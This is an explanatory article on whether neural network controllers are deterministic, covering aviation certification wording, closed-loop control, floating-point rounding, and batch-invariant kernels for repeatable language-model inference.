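# Determinism and chaotic sensitivity in neural network controllers

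## Neural network controllers and what it means to predict them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A learned controller is such a function, or a program built around one, that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions, such as a steering angle, a brake command, or an instruction to turn away from another aircraft. An automatic procedure adjusts its constants using data, whereas a conventional controller's constants come from physics or an engineer's calculations. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) point out in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that the learned constants do not usually correspond to any physical requirement.

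Engineers, regulators and programmers disagree over whether neural network controllers are deterministic. Their practical concern is usually whether anyone can predict what a controller will do, and above all when it will fail.

### From sensor reading to action

A neural network is built from artificial neurons, each of which performs a short calculation. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant (a weight), adds up the products and another constant (a bias), and applies a simple fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, stacking neurons would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

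Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A forward pass is one run of this arithmetic from input to output, with the weights fixed. The controller in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) is typical. It passes readings from a LiDAR, a laser range-finder, through a series of max(0, x) layers and then through a last layer of plain weighted sums, which outputs the control actions.

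A controller that decides whether a car should brake shows all of this at a size one can check by hand. Its inputs are d, the distance to an obstacle in metres, and v, the closing speed in metres per second. It has two neurons in the middle and one at the end:

h1 = max(0, 2v − d)

h2 = max(0, d − 3v)

score = h1 − 0.5·h2 − 1

The car brakes if the score is above 0.

| d (m) | v (m/s) | h1 | h2 | score | action |
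|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | brake |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | no braking |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −6 | no braking |

Anyone who repeats the sums for a row gets the same score again.

Nine constants define this controller: four weights and two biases (both zero) in the hidden layer, and two weights and a bias in the output layer. With so few, one can read off the whole policy. h1 is positive only when the obstacle is less than two seconds away at the current speed, and h2 only when it is more than three seconds away, so the two are never positive together. When h2 is positive, it only lowers a score that is already −1. The second neuron therefore never changes a decision, and the rule simplifies to "brake when d is less than 2v − 1".

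Nobody can do this by inspection for a network of realistic size because, although each step is as elementary as those above, there are too many of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a network with thousands of weights "performing basic arithmetic functions" that an engineer cannot trace to any higher-level requirement.

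### Training and operation

A person picked the nine constants of the braking controller. In a real controller, training sets the constants by searching for weights that make the network perform well. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) trained a steering network of the same general shape. It had two inputs (the car's distance from its path and its angle to that path), one middle layer and one output, the steering command. Its activation function was a smooth S-shaped curve instead of max(0, x). With N neurons in the middle layer, such a network has 4N + 1 constants, which is nine for two neurons and 4,001 for a thousand. Their analysis could handle a network with a thousand neurons.

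They started with random constants, drove a simulated car along a path of straight segments, and computed a loss. Each time step added 100 times the squared distance error, 100,000 times the squared angle error and 100 times the squared steering command to the loss. Finishing far from the end of the path added a final penalty. An evolutionary search algorithm then varied the constants to reduce the loss.

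Chance plays a real part in this. The search starts from random numbers and tries out random variations, and a second run with other random numbers would normally end in different weights, hence a different controller. That is why Durand and colleagues put the seeds of the random-number generators on their list of things to record if anyone is to reproduce a training run. But the chance stays behind in the workshop. When the search ends, engineers freeze the weights and install them in the machine. If the code that runs the model is deterministic and the model does not go on learning, then the model is simply a function of its input, as Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, put it. (Their "if" is a real condition: rounding, and the way a computer groups its work into batches, can upset it.)

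Some controllers keep learning in operation. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and both kinds have flown. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 with a modified F-15B. In the first flights, pre-trained networks only estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. In flights from 2006 to 2008, a network that adjusted its weights in the air helped control the aircraft. It improved pitch handling under structural damage. Results were mixed when control surfaces had faults, with a slightly better pitch rate in some cases but occasional roll oscillations, sustained by the pilot's corrections, in others.

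A controller that keeps learning in operation can still be deterministic, although the FAA's contrast between "fixed and deterministic algorithms" and systems that keep learning may suggest otherwise. The rule for updating the weights is also arithmetic, and the same starting weights and flight history can give the same final weights. But engineers no longer have a fixed controller to test. Gariel and colleagues and Durand and colleagues both exclude learning in operation because the controller in flight would no longer be the one that had been verified.

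### In what sense the network is a statistical model

The phrase "statistical model" accurately describes a neural network, but it is probably the main reason a network's output seems to be a matter of chance. *Machine Learning Construction* (2019) quotes the remark that neural networks are "just nonlinear statistical models". *Neural Networks as Linear Regression* (Loe, Murray and Wu, 2026) introduces statisticians to the subject with a network that corresponds to linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to scattered points. Larger networks can fit curves, but training still minimises the same kinds of quantity. For numerical outputs, the standard quantity is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's output and the recorded answer (*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, 2025).

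The place of the randomness is easiest to see in the formula that *Predicting First Passage Percolation Shapes Using Neural Networks* (2020) uses for the data:

y = f(x) + ε

Here f is the network with its weights, and ε is noise, the scatter of the recorded answers around the network's output. All the randomness is in ε, which the controller doesn't compute when it runs. For example, a line y = 2x + 1 fitted to measurements always gives 7 at x = 3, even if the measurements there were 6.4 and 7.9.

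The same holds when a network's output is meant as a probability, say 0.7 that the object ahead is a pedestrian. The number expresses uncertainty about the object, and the same image will produce 0.7 again if the code is deterministic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the helicopter and avionics industry, describes "probabilistic outputs" that are "neither random nor unpredictable". A frozen network's outputs are indeed not random, but calling them predictable is a much bigger claim that needs its own evidence, because the situations the network will meet do vary at random. Van Dijk, of the avionics company Daedalean, told Aviation Today (2020) that developers must show their data to be representative of "the randomness you're going to find out in the real world".

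### The closed loop

A controller's actions change the world and therefore its own next input. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. A program that labels photographs works differently, because its labels have no influence on which photograph comes next. Some networks on board machines are also not controllers in this sense. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides what to do with the advice.

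Suppose the braking controller runs ten times a second and braking reduces the closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. At d = 10 and v = 6, the car brakes. A tenth of a second later, the speed is 5.5, the distance is about 9.4 and the score is about 0.6, so the car keeps braking. At d = 10 and v = 5.4, the car does not brake at first. One step later, the speed is still 5.4, but the distance has shrunk to 9.46 and the score is 0.34, so the car brakes. A single forward pass gives opposite answers in the two cases, but the visible difference in the loop is only that braking starts one step later, so one has to follow the loop to judge a controller.

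Tuncali and colleagues write the loop as three equations. The state x of the machine changes at a rate f_p(x, u) that depends on the state and on the action u. The sensors deliver y = g(x). The controller computes u = h(y). Putting the second and third into the first gives

rate of change of x = f_p(x, h(g(x)))

which contains nothing but x. For their steering example, with the car at constant speed V on a straight path, the angle error changes at the rate −u, and the distance error at a rate that simplifies to V times the sine of the angle error. Since u depends only on those two errors, the present errors fix the entire future path.

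Real driving involves gusts, worn tyres and other drivers, which the model's equations leave out, so two drives with the same controller will differ even if the controller is deterministic. A test engineer therefore can't tell from this difference alone whether the controller is deterministic.

### Deterministic, stochastic, and controllers with memory

A controller is deterministic if the same complete input and internal state always give the same output. It is stochastic if the output depends partly on a random draw. Durand and colleagues call a controller deterministic if a given input always gives the same output. This shorter definition is enough for the networks they consider, but the longer one avoids two common mistakes.

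"Complete" rules out inputs that only look the same. Two camera images of the same runway, taken a moment apart, may be indistinguishable to a person but differ in thousands of pixel values. If the controller's outputs for the two images also differ, that is not evidence against determinism.

The phrase "internal state" covers controllers with memory. Tuncali and colleagues distinguish stateless controllers, whose output depends only on the present input, from stateful ones, whose output also depends on information kept from earlier steps. A feedforward network, in which numbers pass only from input to output, is stateless. A recurrent network, which feeds some of its earlier results back in, is stateful. The braking controller becomes stateful if we add a rule that once the car is braking, it keeps braking until the score falls below −0.5. At d = 10 and v = 5.4 the score is −0.2, so a car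 that was already braking continues to brake, while a car that was not braking does nothing. An observer who logs only d and v will see two different outputs for the same input and may well report a random fault. If the log also includes the previous action, the same logged values always give the same output.

ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The version modelled in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) has five networks, each of which turns five input numbers into five scores, one for each possible manoeuvre. Only one network runs at each step, and the previous command determines which, so the controller has memory even though the networks do not.

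A programmer could make the braking controller stochastic by converting the score s into a braking probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and letting a random draw decide. The car would then brake in about 73 per cent of cases at v = 6 and about 45 per cent at v = 5.4, with the weights and the forward pass unchanged. Whether a learned controller is stochastic thus depends on how the programmer uses the network's output as well as on the network. It also depends on what counts as internal state. Computers normally produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the seed, so the program is still deterministic if the generator's state is counted as part of the internal state.

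People sometimes use "deterministic" more loosely, to mean conventional, logic-based software as opposed to machine learning. The Air Current, an aviation news service, lists this usage in its glossary alongside the same-input-same-output definition. In this looser sense, a neural network is non-deterministic by definition, even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

### Three questions about prediction

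EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines predictability as the degree to which one can make a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state, and says that lack of information and excessive complexity can limit it. The definition does not mention determinism. Someone who asks whether a learned controller is predictable may mean any of three questions.

Does the output repeat? If the car braked on Monday at d = 10 and v = 6, will it brake on Tuesday given exactly the same inputs and internal state?

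The braking decision changes between 6 and 5.4 metres per second, and no speed sensor is exact, so a small measurement error could change the decision. EASA uses a separate term, stability of the model, to mean that small disturbances of the input leave the output nearly unchanged. Bezzecchi and colleagues assert that a trained model "will respond consistently" to similar inputs, whereas Gariel and colleagues warn that the output can change suddenly between nearly identical images. In a closed loop, small differences can also grow over time. The extreme case is chaos, in which a deterministic system magnifies tiny differences exponentially.

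Foreseeing failure would mean saying, before the car is on the road, in which situations it will not brake when it should, or at least how often this will happen.

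## The dispute over whether neural network software is deterministic

The US Federal Aviation Administration has published contradictory answers to whether neural network software always produces the same output from the same input. The main standards committee on AI in aviation has done much the same, even though this should be the easiest of these questions to settle.

### What regulators and standards bodies have written

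The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress ordered in 2018, is undated, but its latest references are from 2021. The plan attributes the difficulty of certifying AI algorithms to their "evolving, non-deterministic nature". It explains that current practice requires engineers to verify "repeatable and deterministic results", which many machine-learning technologies do not produce. One of the two documents it cites for this is a 2016 report called *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, so the agency seems to have had in mind systems that change in operation. But the plan also assumes that the algorithm is "locked" and has stopped learning before deployment, so the most obvious reason for calling it non-deterministic, that it evolves, does not apply.

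In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA counts "learned" AI as deterministic and distinguishes it from "learning" AI. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, states on one slide that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms". The distinction matters for certification because engineers can assess a learned system before use, monitor it in service, and assess each retrained version again. For a learning system, they would have to show that the learning process itself is safe.

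The roadmap is not consistent, though. Five pages after the passage on learned AI, the FAA asks for testing tools compatible with "the stochastic nature of AI", and five pages after that it calls a trained model "just a mathematical function" whose implementation is "entirely traditional". In the text around the word "stochastic", the agency worries that engineers cannot trace the weights to requirements, that reviewers often cannot make sense of the weights or the training data, and that analysts may be unable to identify the anomalous ways a system can fail. These concerns would also apply to a network that always gave the same output for the same input.

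SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up the joint standards committee in 2019. According to the scope text on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. The committee's slides on the standard it is drafting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), present almost the opposite view, that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

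The first issue of that standard will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not adapt afterwards. It also excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Neither the scope text nor the slides explain how AI in general can be fundamentally non-deterministic while a deployed model is ordinary software. Most likely, the scope text describes the technology as a whole, including training, while the slides describe the model deployed on the aircraft.

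European regulators have become more careful in their wording. NASA slides from 2021 reproduce EASA's list of challenges at the time, which included a "lack of predictability and explainability" due to the models' "statistical nature" and complexity. The closest item in EASA's 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is about "limits to human comprehension" of the software's behaviour, given the models' "stochastic origin" and complexity. The newer wording is better because it attributes the randomness to how the model was trained and the limit to what people can understand.

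EASA also defines a model as a parameterised function from inputs to outputs, and writes the stability of a model as a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Under this formula, if two inputs differ by less than δ, their outputs differ by less than ε. The formula only makes sense if each input x has a single output f(x). EASA therefore assumes here that the same input always produces the same output, and asks how small changes in the input affect the output.

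The rules are unfinished. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* dates the proposal to November 2025 and reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. In June 2026 EASA extended its concept paper to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during the operation, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding or penalising the effects of its actions. Engineers can freeze a network trained this way like any other, so it need not be "learning" AI in the FAA's sense.

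### Avionics developers

Developers who want to sell certified products object to the word "non-deterministic". Evans (2025) reported in *Certifying the Future* that Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace told a panel session at a business aviation convention that the company trains its networks offline and freezes them: "Same input, same output every time." He conceded that "deterministic AI" sounds like a contradiction.

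Ford has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone who has the device can feed it the same numbers twice to check his claim. The claim is also an easy one for Collins to make, because the network it took to the FAA is the small one that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe that network as a compact replacement for a slower conventional algorithm. Ford's experience with it is therefore weak evidence about a large vision network on hardware that does thousands of calculations in parallel.

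Wes Ryan, who moderated the panel and had spent 20 years at the FAA, said, "The challenge isn't proving performance. It's proving predictability." Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation said that determinism is as much about architecture as about algorithms, and described layers of hardware and software that detect a failing model and switch the aircraft to a safe mode. These layers can limit the harm from a bad output, but they do not change whether the network is deterministic.

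### Self-driving cars

Koopman, Kane and Black distinguish two problems that the aviation documents tend to merge. In *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a blog post taken from their conference paper, they call some algorithms inherently non-deterministic and give the example of randomised path planning, which tries randomly chosen routes and keeps one that looks good. Other algorithms, they write, are brittle. For example, a perception network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another that looks identical to a human viewer.

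A car can pass a test by luck whether its controller is stochastic or deterministic. Suppose that a car's pedestrian detector is broken, and that its planner picks at random among ten routes, one of which would hit the pedestrian. The car passes one test with a probability of 0.9, ten repetitions with a probability of about 0.35, and fifty with a probability of about 0.005, so enough repetitions will almost certainly reveal the fault. If the planner instead always takes the third route, which happens to be clear, the car passes every repetition but would still hit a pedestrian standing on that route. Repeating the same test therefore exposes luck only when the controller is stochastic, and testers of a deterministic controller have to change the scene.

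Koopman and colleagues discuss randomly varying test cases because a system can in effect memorise a fixed test. They warn that varying the geometry of the traffic probably does little to reveal a network that has memorised how objects look. They add that when many responses are acceptable, testers need another program to judge each one, and this program becomes safety-critical too.

A commenter on the post with many years in railway signalling objected that making a non-deterministic system safe is like making Russian roulette safe without removing the bullet. Someone who was working on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, agreed that the problem is hard and said a strong safety culture was required.

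The signalling engineer is right that randomness makes analysis and testing harder. But most of the comment is about complexity, which the engineer calls the enemy of safety, and about the difference between railways and cars. A railway has its own track and a known safe state. A car in a snowstorm risks a crash if it keeps driving, and its passengers may freeze if it stops. It would face this dilemma even if its software used no randomness.

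### Language models and the word "chaotic"

Programmers have the same dispute about large language models, the networks behind chatbots. The network scores every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and the surrounding program usually picks one by a weighted random draw. Everyone agrees that the draw is stochastic, but programmers disagree about what to call the software when the user turns the draw off and the program always takes the top score. Some still call it non-deterministic, because the same question can still get different answers. Others reply that the network only does arithmetic and should be called "chaotic", because a trivial change to the question can change the whole answer.

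Chaos alone cannot explain why the same question would produce two different answers. A chaotic system is deterministic by definition, so two runs that start out exactly equal stay equal, however much the system magnifies differences. Something must have differed between the runs before chaos could magnify it.

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a preprint submitted to the journal *Artificial Life*, supply the missing step and make the strongest case here for real indeterminism. Computers round their sums, so the total can depend slightly on the order of the additions, and large parallel systems do not keep to one order. This gives a tiny numerical noise, which the chaotic dynamics of the network then amplify into visibly different behaviour. (They go on to suggest that unrepeatable computation has a "mortal nature" and might be a basis for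 lifelike autonomy, which is a separate thesis and does not affect the mechanism.)

Each side therefore describes half of the mechanism. How much this mechanism affects a controller depends on the installation, because there is no noise of this kind to amplify unless the order of operations varies. A frozen network that performs its additions in a fixed order will repeat its results, however chaotic it is.

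### The argument for determinism, premise by premise

The case that Ford and others make can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. The weights are the same in both runs.
2. Each operation is a function: given the same numbers, it returns the same result.
3. The computer performs the operations in the same order in both runs.

Conclusion: equal inputs give equal outputs.

The argument is valid. If two runs have the same input and weights, the first operation returns the same result in both. The next operation therefore receives the same numbers, and so on through the last operation, which produces the output. For a controller with memory, "input" must include whatever it has stored from earlier steps.

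An untrained network with random weights would satisfy all three premises, because none of them concerns how the engineers found the weights, how many there are, whether anyone understands them, or whether the network performs well.

Most of the objections are easy to classify by the premise in dispute. People who call AI non-deterministic because it keeps learning deny that the weights stay the same. They are wrong about frozen networks, which regulators have concentrated on so far.

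Randomised planners and chatbots that choose their words at random violate the premise that each operation is a function. This objection is valid, but it usually applies to the program around the network rather than the network itself. In the car example, the planner could be random while every network in the car was deterministic.

Karelin and colleagues deny that the order of operations is fixed. A developer can check whether they are right about a given machine, because the answer depends on its processor and software.

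Bezzecchi and colleagues mention a difficulty that looks similar. Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small avionics unit, and the conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies. EASA wants applicants to document the conversion and demonstrate that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. But these discrepancies are between two different programs, each of which may always give the same output for the same input. They are therefore not evidence against any of the premises, although they do mean that test results from the training computer may not hold for the aircraft.

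Another common objection is that a real sensor never delivers exactly the same input twice. This is nearly always true. It doesn't refute the claim that the software is deterministic, but it makes that claim less useful on the road. Determinism still matters in the laboratory, where engineers can feed the recorded inputs and stored state from an incident back into a deterministic controller and reproduce its mistake.

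The objections that neural networks are brittle, that their weights are untraceable and that they are highly complex do not contradict the premises of the argument that the software is deterministic. Someone who raises them can accept that equal inputs give equal outputs and still doubt that this property is worth much.

### Six meanings of "non-deterministic"

People in this dispute use "non-determinism" to mean at least six different things. Only two of them are non-determinism in the strict sense, where the same complete input and internal state can produce different outputs.

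| Meaning | Example | Non-deterministic in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | A planner picks routes at random | Yes, unless the random-number generator's state counts as internal state |
| Unrepeatable run | The hardware adds numbers in a varying order | Yes, unless the order of the additions counts as internal state |
| Changing weights | A network adjusts itself in flight | No: the internal state has changed |
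| Sensitivity | A network detects a pedestrian in one image and misses them in a near-identical one | No: the inputs differ |
| No specification to check against | Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement | No |
| Unforeseen by the user | A frozen network fails in a situation nobody tested | No |

Much of the official talk of "stochastic" AI probably stems from the lack of a specification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, conventional certification assumes that engineers write down what the software should do and then check it with deterministic tests. Either the software gives the required result or it has a bug. A network that must recognise pedestrians has no list of required results for every possible image. Its developers can only promise something like "at most one miss in a thousand", so a single miss doesn't show whether the network meets its requirement. SAE International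 and EUROCAE write in their slides that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The evidence is therefore statistical, which makes it easy to call the software stochastic even though it may be entirely deterministic.

Older measures of test quality also fail for neural networks. Testers of conventional code record how much of the program their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. This can also leave a certification engineer feeling that normal methods don't work on the software, but again the reason isn't randomness.

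The characteristics that the FAA now wants developers to specify fit this reading. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency has listed six in its meetings with industry: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. The list does not include repeatability, which the FAA may regard as settled for frozen networks or as a matter for existing software standards.

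Random draws and unrepeatable runs both count as non-determinism in the strict sense. Random draws are easier to deal with because a programmer put them in the code and can remove them, or can store the seed so that they repeat. Unrepeatable runs are harder to deal with because nobody chose them. The program is deterministic if the order of the additions is treated as part of the machine's state, but this is little help to an engineer who has no record of that order and no way to reproduce it. For that engineer, the software is non-deterministic in practice, even with frozen weights and no random draws in the code.

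## Why the same input can give different outputs

A neural network with fixed weights and no random sampling can still give different outputs for the same input if something else differs between runs. Most measurements of this come from large language models, because it is easy to send them the same question a thousand times and compare the answers word by word. A controller's network performs largely the same multiplications and additions, so its outputs can vary for the same reasons.

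### Random draws and greedy decoding

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or word fragment) a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program uses these to pick the next token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

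Text can be repeatable without greedy decoding. *Batch Invariance*, which documents the repeatable mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives examples with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed of 42. But the seed fixes only the random draws, so the probabilities must also repeat. Suppose the stochastic version of the braking controller brakes whenever the drawn number is below its braking probability. With a draw of 0.7300, it brakes if the probability is 0.7301 but not if it is 0.7299.

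### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote in September 2025, explains the consequences with a three-digit format. In that format 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250, because there is no room for the last digits of 1253.4. The common "double precision" format keeps about 16 digits, but it loses small numbers in the same way (1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros):

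(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer would need 22 digits to store the sum in brackets, which is more than it can keep. It drops the 0.1, and the subtraction cannot bring it back. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. He also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

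Rounding alone doesn't make a program unrepeatable. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) calls the belief that it does a common misconception. A rounded sum is inexact, but the error is the same on every run if the program, hardware, configuration and order of operations don't change.

Shorter number formats make the rounding errors larger. Many networks run in BF16 or FP16, which take half the memory of FP32. BF16 stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 stores 10, and FP32 stores 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up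 to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well. In FP32, both orders give the same total for these numbers.

### When a last digit changes an action

Suppose the car with the braking controller moves slowly towards a wall at v = 0.55, with d = 0.1. The second neuron is off, so the score is 2v − d − 1, which is exactly 0, and the car should not brake. In double precision, the network computes 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, then subtracts 1 to get 0, so the car does not brake. The shortened rule, "brake when d is less than 2v − 1", is algebraically equivalent, but a computer following it calculates 1.1 − 1 first and gets 0.10000000000000009. This is more than 0.1, so the car brakes.

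Such cases are rare because they occur only at near-ties, where a different order of addition can shift the scores by more than the margin. At d = 10 and v = 6 the score is 1, and an error in the sixteenth digit cannot bring it down to 0. With BF16-sized errors of up to 0.008 and scores spread evenly between −5 and 5, about one situation in 600 would be close enough to the threshold for the action to change.

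If two actions score almost equally and the braking controller picks the other one, the car brakes a step earlier or later, and the next decision uses a different sensor reading. In a language model, the chosen token becomes part of the next input, so one changed token can alter all the text after it. Yuan and colleagues show where two greedy runs on the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Shifts of several percentage points are possible because rounding differences can grow through a network's layers.

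### Batch size on shared servers

Atil and colleagues gave language models the same tests repeatedly at temperature 0 and found that accuracy on a task could vary by more than ten per cent between runs (*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, 2024).

The usual explanation, which Karelin and colleagues also give, is parallel execution. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large networks, does thousands of calculations at once and might add the results in whatever order they finish.

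Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab rejects the explanation that language models' outputs vary because GPU cores finish in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical to the last bit, even though the GPU worked in parallel and rounded throughout. Finishing order matters only if the program uses "atomic adds", in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. A language model's forward pass normally contains none. Instead, the software divides a long sum into fixed parts and combines the partial sums in a fixed order, so the server produces the same output if it processes exactly the same batch of requests twice.

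Servers process requests from many users together to keep the GPU busy, so the batch size varies with demand. In a large batch, each core can do one request's entire sum. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores. It may add 100 numbers in one go when the server is busy and in five groups of 20 when it is quiet, which changes the rounding. The user can't see the other requests or the change of method. Servers that run on CPUs have the same problem.

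Horace He showed that the other rows in a batch can affect a row's result, even though they would have no effect in exact arithmetic. He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference is less alarming than it looks, because the calculation adds products as large as a million that nearly cancel.

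The remedy is to make the kernels, the small programs that perform each operation on the GPU, batch-invariant. A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Only three operations in the forward pass need this change: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, He used one configuration for all sizes, which reduced its speed by about 20 per cent. Attention is harder because it often has to split its sums to be fast enough. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 stored values into four groups of 250 in one run and into a different number of groups in another. The batch-invariant kernel always divides them at the same points, into three groups of 256 and a last group of 232.

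He tested the kernels on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary kernels, he got 80 different answers, and the most common occurred 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since changing the kernels removed all the variation.

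The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the default settings and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds.

### Number formats, chips and near-ties

The post quotes a sentence from a preprint by Yuan and colleagues as an example of the usual explanation, but their experiment doesn't depend on that explanation. They looked for differences between twelve configurations, rather than between repeated runs on one. The configurations combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran four language models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with greedy decoding.

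The number format made a large difference. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations of 9.15 per cent in BF16 (about three problems), 5.74 per cent in FP16 and zero in FP32. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 per cent in BF16. Even so, over 90 per cent of its answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32, so many answers were worded differently but reached the same result.

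FP32 makes the rounding differences smaller, so fewer near-ties flip. The order of addition can still vary, so 2.2 per cent of the answers still diverged. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 but calculating in FP32. This uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of the answers diverge.

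In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly instead of checking only whether the output words changed. They ran ten questions 50 times each, in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four types of GPU, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each step. For about 90 per cent of these probabilities, the range over the 50 runs was below 0.01 per cent, and for roughly 1 per cent it reached 5 per cent. Most of the recorded tokens had almost no chance of being selected, so the low typical figure is less reassuring than it looks.

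The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and much larger between about 0.2 and 0.8, although the logits varied by similar amounts throughout. The softmax function explains this difference. With only two candidate tokens, it reduces to the formula for the stochastic braking controller's braking probability, with the difference between the two logits in place of the score. When the logits are equal, a shift of 0.1 in their difference raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.525, but the same shift raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. Fu and colleagues infer that one can estimate how vulnerable an answer is from a single run by looking for steps where several tokens have similar probabilities. For a controller, the equivalent would be to log the margin at each step.

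Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. They measured different things. At each batch size, Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared hardware set-ups. Neither result justifies a general rule that large or small batches are safer.

### Deterministic modes and their price

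Serving software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another popular serving program, in the same month as He's post. vLLM now also has a batch-invariant mode, which its developers still label as beta.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the vLLM and SGLang modes by comparing the complete list of logits bit by bit. With vLLM's mode, the logits matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1-8B. On Gemma 3-4B, they matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server split the prompt into different portions. SGLang's mode also failed on Gemma. On Llama, its results depended on the attention software. The logits matched in every comparison with one option, but with the other they matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between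 text generated token by token and the same text processed in one go.

Qin and colleagues point out that a bitwise mismatch is not necessarily a bug and may not change any words in the output. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1-8B but not Gemma 3, so the failures on Gemma don't contradict its documentation. But they do mean that users who turn on a "deterministic mode" still have to test it with their own model and hardware.

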